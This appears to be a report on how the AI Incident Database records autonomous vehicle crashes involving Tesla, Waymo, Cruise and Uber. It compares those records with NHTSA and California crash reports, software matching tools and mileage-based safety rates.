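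Incident 711 has the opposite problem. The editors dated it 26 April 2024, when NHTSA announced that it would examine whether Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million vehicles was adequate. All the crashes happened before then, and under the guide, an investigation's date is only a fallback. One of the two attached reports gives 13 fatal crashes and the other 14 deaths, which may be consistent, since a crash can kill more than one person. Paeth and colleagues cite this record as an example of reporting that groups crashes together and gives editors no way to separate them.

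The single record for Incident 889 is easier to defend. It covers Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The collisions involved the same feature and similar obstacles, so a separate record for each would be of little use.

Three of the other Tesla records meet the requirement for a specific event. Incident 434 covers an eight-car pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel in November 2022 that left nine people with minor injuries. Incident 940 covers a Cybertruck that hit a pole in Reno, Nevada, in February 2025. Both drivers said they had been using Full Self-Driving.

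The third is Incident 1686, about the crash that killed Benavides Leon. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S towards a three-way stop near Key Largo, Florida, according to the Miami Herald. The car went through the intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured. In 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $42 million compensatory and $200 million punitive.

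Judging by the record's number, editors created it after July 2026, more than seven years after the crash. The verdict alone would justify a separate record under the guide's exception for distinct institutional responses. But the editors' description omits that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, a detail that matters a great deal for comparing this crash with others.

### Nineteen school buses in one record

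Texas officials said that Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times during the school year that began in 2025. The AI Incident Database covers all of these violations in one record, Incident 1300, which has three reports.

This is a sensible way to save time, since the same company's cars broke the same traffic law in the same school district. But McGregor and colleagues designed variants for this situation. An editor could have written up the first pass and listed the other 18 under it, each with a date and a number. Without such a list, readers can't tell which passes came after Waymo's software updates, although the editors note that some did.

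It is also unclear which incidents the record covers. Its title and description are about Texas, but one of its three reports, from USA Today, is about a Waymo that passed a school bus in Atlanta. Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) suggests that this was not the only such pass there. The editors dated the record 4 December 2025, when Reuters reported that NHTSA had asked Waymo for more information. NHTSA had already opened its evaluation on 17 October, and the guide's preferred date would be that of the earliest identifiable pass.

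A later case in Austin shows the risk of assuming that all these passes had the same cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a pass on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The system sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

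The bus's cameras would have recorded much the same thing if the software had misread the stop arms by itself. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but improving how the software recognises buses would not stop a person from giving the wrong answer. An editor could still argue that the same system was involved, because the guide's definition of an AI system includes its human operators. The causes are much less clearly "substantially similar".

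### Why news reports rarely establish the same cause

The pages for Incidents 4, 20, 52, 321, 353, 711, 726 and 1300 list no variants. These are only some of the vehicle records, but they include the Autopilot collection and the school buses, where variants would be most useful. Editors may prefer separate records or collections. They would also struggle to apply the test, because it depends on causes, and Paeth and colleagues found that reports of autonomous vehicle crashes often lack technical details that would distinguish one crash from another.

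The driver in the tunnel pile-up blamed Full Self-Driving for braking unexpectedly. The AI Incident Database's *Report 2635*, a CNN story from 2023, cites government data showing that driver-assistance technology was involved. This supports the driver's claim that the system was on, but it doesn't explain why the car braked. Incident 208 covers similar complaints of sudden braking, which rose after Tesla stopped fitting radar to some models. An editor would need evidence that the same fault caused both the pile-up and those complaints before grouping them.

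Accounts of the Cybertruck crash differ on the kind of failure involved. The AIID's editors wrote that the driver blamed "unknown mechanical issues". The OECD's *Tesla Cybertruck FSD Malfunction Leads to Crash* (2025), a summary written by software, attributes the crash to Full Self-Driving failing to merge or turn. That entry is dated 11 February, six days before the date in Incident 940, so the AIID's editors may have used the date of a later news story.

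A full investigation can settle such questions. For Huang's crash, the NTSB found that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Huang did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective. An editor could compare each finding with another crash. But few crashes get an investigation like this, and the findings come long after the first news stories.

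Even detailed accounts may not show whether two crashes belong in one record. Marquette Law School compares the Key Largo crash with the June 2026 crash into a home in Katy, Texas, and says that both drivers had pressed the accelerator and were far above the speed limit. But the Key Largo car had an older system, and the guide requires the same system for a variant. The evidence that the Katy driver pressed the accelerator is also weaker than the comparison implies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot* page, that claim came from Tesla's vice president for Autopilot, and NHTSA was still investigating. Linking the crashes as related incidents would be safer than treating them as variants.

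*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the important evidence in the Key Largo crash was data that had been missing. Reporters who covered the crash in 2019 could not have used it.

### Can software match reports to records?

Searching for an existing record takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program converts the title and text of a new report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every incident, then ranks the incidents by how close their numbers are to the report's.

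The researchers trained several language models on 75% of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The best model put the correct incident in its top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. Its rate fell to 77.2% when it had only titles. In a separate test, the researchers added training data in chronological order, and accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, though it dipped to 88.3% in between.

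These results suggest that the program could save editors a lot of searching when a second or third article about a known crash arrives. They don't show that it could recognise a new crash. The program always returns a ranked list of existing incidents, even when none of them matches. In the test, every report had a correct match, because editors had already assigned it to a record.

This test differs from an editor's real task. Each of the 815 incidents began with a first report, so for roughly a fifth of the 3,805 reports, the right answer on arrival was that no record existed yet. For those reports, the test gave the program a record that editors had written later, often from that same report.

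The program also learns from the editors' past decisions, including questionable ones. If an article about Huang's death is attached only to Incident 20, the test scores Incident 20 as correct and Huang's own record as wrong. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text may miss causal mechanisms, and they have not tried the program in the editors' workflow.

The database already has a simpler feature that suggests similar incidents based on their wording, but it can miss duplicates. Banner and Brown both died in Florida when a Tesla on Autopilot went under a tractor-trailer, nearly three years apart. On the page for Incident 353, which covers Banner's crash, the feature lists Brown's death as the most similar incident, followed by the Autopilot collection and Google's collision with a bus. It does not list Incident 230, the duplicate record of Banner's death.

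## What can researchers learn from the records, and what can they not?

Researchers can use the AI Incident Database to learn what people publicly said about a crash and how companies and authorities responded. The records are less useful for learning why a vehicle crashed, and they can't show how often vehicles crash.

### Missing facts and disagreeing annotators

News reports often lack technical details, but the company involved may not have every detail either, according to Paeth and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 incidents in 2024. A car's logs may have recorded too little, or someone may have destroyed them. A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore leave some gaps, and researchers still could not determine what would have happened without the AI system.

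Researchers who need more than a title and a description can use the taxonomies, which are sets of labels that annotators add to records. The taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. A broken bone is easy to label, but two annotators could reasonably disagree about how to label the fear of the passenger two men trapped in a Waymo. CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to reduce such disagreement, but some remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

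Annotators use the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to record what a system was supposed to do, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm. They mark each entry as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. After the Tempe crash, for example, an annotator could have marked a software fault as potential when two anonymous sources described one, then revised the entry once the NTSB had published its findings. A researcher who wants only firm evidence can leave out the potential causes.

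GMF covers only technical failures, so it works less well for a system that did what its designers intended and still contributed to harm. It is also hard to apply to a record like Incident 711, whose crashes may involve several versions of Autopilot. Few records have GMF or CSET labels. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied GMF to 188 incidents and CSET's taxonomy to 214.

### The same labels for three very different records

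Software can label far more records than people can, but the results may be too coarse to be useful. The database uses software to apply a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which has seven broad risk domains divided into subdomains. AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, on the Tempe crash, has these MIT labels:

- Risk subdomain: lack of capability or robustness
- Entity presented as the main cause: AI
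- Timing: post-deployment
- Intent: unintentional

The AI Incident Database gives the same four labels to the Uber crash, the Autopilot investigation (Incident 711) and the Cruise dragging (Incident 726). But Uber was testing a prototype with an operator on board, Tesla's customers were supposed to supervise Autopilot, and the Cruise car had no driver.

Some of the labels are also questionable. The NTSB named the Uber operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, so the label "AI" is at best incomplete. "Post-deployment" is an odd description of a system that Uber was still developing. A researcher could use these labels to separate vehicle crashes from, say, deepfake scams, but not to compare one crash with another.

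### Why record counts are not safety rates

In their advice to researchers, Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The database doesn't collect any such measure, so ten records could represent ten crashes in 100,000 miles, which would be alarming, or in 100 million miles, which would be reassuring.

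The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile had fallen. Most of the crashes were minor.

Press attention also affects the counts. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. A robotaxi collision in San Francisco will probably get a news story, while a driver-assistance crash on a rural road may get none, or one in a language that none of the database's editors read. A country with no records may therefore have had many crashes.

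Companies also keep changing their software without changing its name. Atherton and McGregor caution that a system named in 2022 may differ from the one with the same name in 2026. A count of Full Self-Driving crashes over several years could therefore combine faults that Tesla has since fixed with faults it introduced later.

The totals on a company's page can change without a new crash, because editors merge duplicate names and retag old records. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they accessed or exported the data, so that others can reproduce the count. A company may have a high total just because it has many products.

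### Crash reports to the federal regulator

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, under a Standing General Order. The order named 106 manufacturers and operators as of May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It covers crashes on public roads in the United States in which a self-driving or driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The other reporting conditions depend on which type of system was involved.

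| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if the company expects it to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or its vehicle hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

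These rules took effect on 16 June 2025, when NHTSA amended the order to reduce paperwork. Before then, companies also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which the car needed towing. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, criticised that change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* and argued that the department should be strengthening the programme.

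The amendment also removed many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. A researcher comparing totals from before and after June 2025 could mistake the effect of the new threshold for an improvement in safety. Waymo (2025) published notes on how it incorporated the change into its safety statistics.

NHTSA estimates that companies will have to report about 5,425 automated-driving crashes and 3,704 driver-assistance crashes a year. It said the driver-assistance figure was consistent with the reports it had been receiving under the new rules. The automated-driving estimate works out to roughly 1,360 crashes every three months, while Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 had 18 vehicle and robot incidents worldwide.

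### What 970 California reports contain

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has collected collision reports since 2014. A company testing self-driving cars in the state has ten days to report any collision on a public road that causes death, injury or even slight property damage. Driver-assistance systems are exempt. The company completes the form itself, and its representative certifies the contents under penalty of perjury.

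In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 970 of these reports, dated October 2014 to March 2026. They had a version of ChatGPT answer 25 questions about each report, then used a set of rules to sort the crashes into types. In the most common type, with 266 reports (27.4%), another vehicle rear-ended a stopped self-driving car. NHTSA's new threshold is likely to exclude many crashes of this kind, so the state and federal data on the same fleet could differ considerably.

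In their reports, the manufacturers blamed the other road user in 82.9% of cases and the self-driving car in 14.0%. Alam and colleagues caution against treating this as the true division of responsibility. The manufacturers have an obvious interest in how readers assign blame.

The reports also often omit details needed to reconstruct a crash. The self-driving car's speed was missing in 75.6% of cases and the other party's in 87.9%. Each party's lane was missing in more than three-quarters of cases. Without speeds and positions, a researcher often can't tell whether a self-driving car braked unusually hard before the car behind hit it.

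Some of these gaps may come from the method, because the researchers told ChatGPT to leave an answer blank if it was less than 50% confident. Their rules flagged 686 reports as inconsistent about how the vehicles had moved. They attributed three-quarters of those inconsistencies to contradictions within the report or to problems with their own software.

Researchers need to standardize company names before counting reports by company. Cruise appears as both "Cruise LLC" (137 reports) and "GM Cruise LLC" (102), and Zoox's reports are split between two spellings. A ranking based on the raw labels would understate both companies' totals.

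### Waymo's records, crashes and miles

Waymo publishes its mileage, which makes it a good test of what researchers can conclude from each source. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

If a researcher counted only the four AI Incident Database records about the towed pickup, the San Francisco cyclist, the cat and the Santa Monica child, dividing Waymo's mileage by four would give one collision per 68 million miles, a rate far too low to be believable. Searching the database for every Waymo collision would raise the count, but it would still find only the crashes that someone had publicised and an editor had added.

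Dividing the number of California reports by the same mileage doesn't give a meaningful crash rate. Alam and colleagues found 424 reports under the name "Waymo LLC", which would give 1.6 crashes per million miles. But the crashes all happened in California and may have involved cars with a human operator, while the mileage covers only driverless trips and includes other states.

A proper comparison needs crashes and miles from the same places, dates and type of driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made one using about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives these results:

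| Driver | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.28 |
| Human drivers | 4.06 |

At its crash rate in that study, Waymo would have about 347 crashes over 271.3 million miles. The true number could be higher or lower because the study covered less than a fifth of that distance, and both the software and the service areas have changed.

The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers under the conditions it examined, a conclusion nobody could have reached from incident records. But researchers can't make this comparison for every company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not their mileage or whether a human was driving.

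### Limits of the official data

After several people and organisations commented on its 2026 plan to renew the reporting rules, NHTSA decided against collecting mileage. It uses the reports as an early warning of defects and did not design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

Companies also differ in how much they know about their own crashes. A robotaxi operator usually has detailed sensor data. A carmaker whose driver-assistance system sends back little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. A comparison between carmakers could therefore make the one that monitors its cars most closely look less safe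 than it is.

Individual entries can also be wrong or incomplete. Companies must report an alleged crash before they have verified it, and some have confused automated driving with driver assistance. They can ask NHTSA not to publish the written account of the crash, the software version, or whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for. The public files give only the month of a crash, so it can be hard to match an entry to a news story.

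Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA declined, partly because checks would delay the reports, but it does compare company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. These comparisons matter because companies can leave out important facts. For example, both of Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA about the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian left out the dragging.

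### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a third kind of source, uses software to collect news stories from around the world, group them into events and write the summaries. The software is faster than human editors but can group stories poorly.

The OECD's entry *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Injury and Fire Incidents* (2026) combines two crashes. In Atlanta, a rear-end collision started a fire and injured two people. In Los Angeles, a collision critically injured a woman and sent others to hospital. An editor at the AI Incident Database would normally create a record for each crash, but anyone counting the OECD's entries would count the two crashes as one.

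The summary also leaves out which vehicle hit which. The monitor's explanation for including the entry is that Waymo's system "directly led to" the injuries, but a rear-end collision could just as easily mean that a human driver hit the Waymo, which the California reports show is the most common type of crash. The OECD notes that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, and researchers should check the underlying news stories before using an entry as evidence of cause.

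### What a narrative archive adds

NHTSA's definition of a crash requires a physical impact, and the agency decided in 2026 not to make companies report near misses. Its crash data would therefore omit the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin, and any car that passed a school bus or entered a closed construction zone without hitting anything. The AI Incident Database includes all these events. According to its record of the November 2026 floods in San Francisco, a passenger waited about 30 minutes for staff to move a stalled Waymo remotely, and the company paused its Bay Area service until the next morning. These details may be more useful than a crash rate to a city official planning for emergencies.

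The archive also covers times and places that the official data do not. The deaths of Brown, Herzberg, Huang, Banner and Benavides Leon all happened before NHTSA's order began in 2021. California's reports exclude driver-assistance systems, and neither scheme covers the Tesla crashes in Taiwan, Japan, China and Greece.

A historian or policy researcher can also use the attached reports to follow a dispute over time, such as the one about what caused the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg. A crash table would list that crash in one row and omit the dispute.
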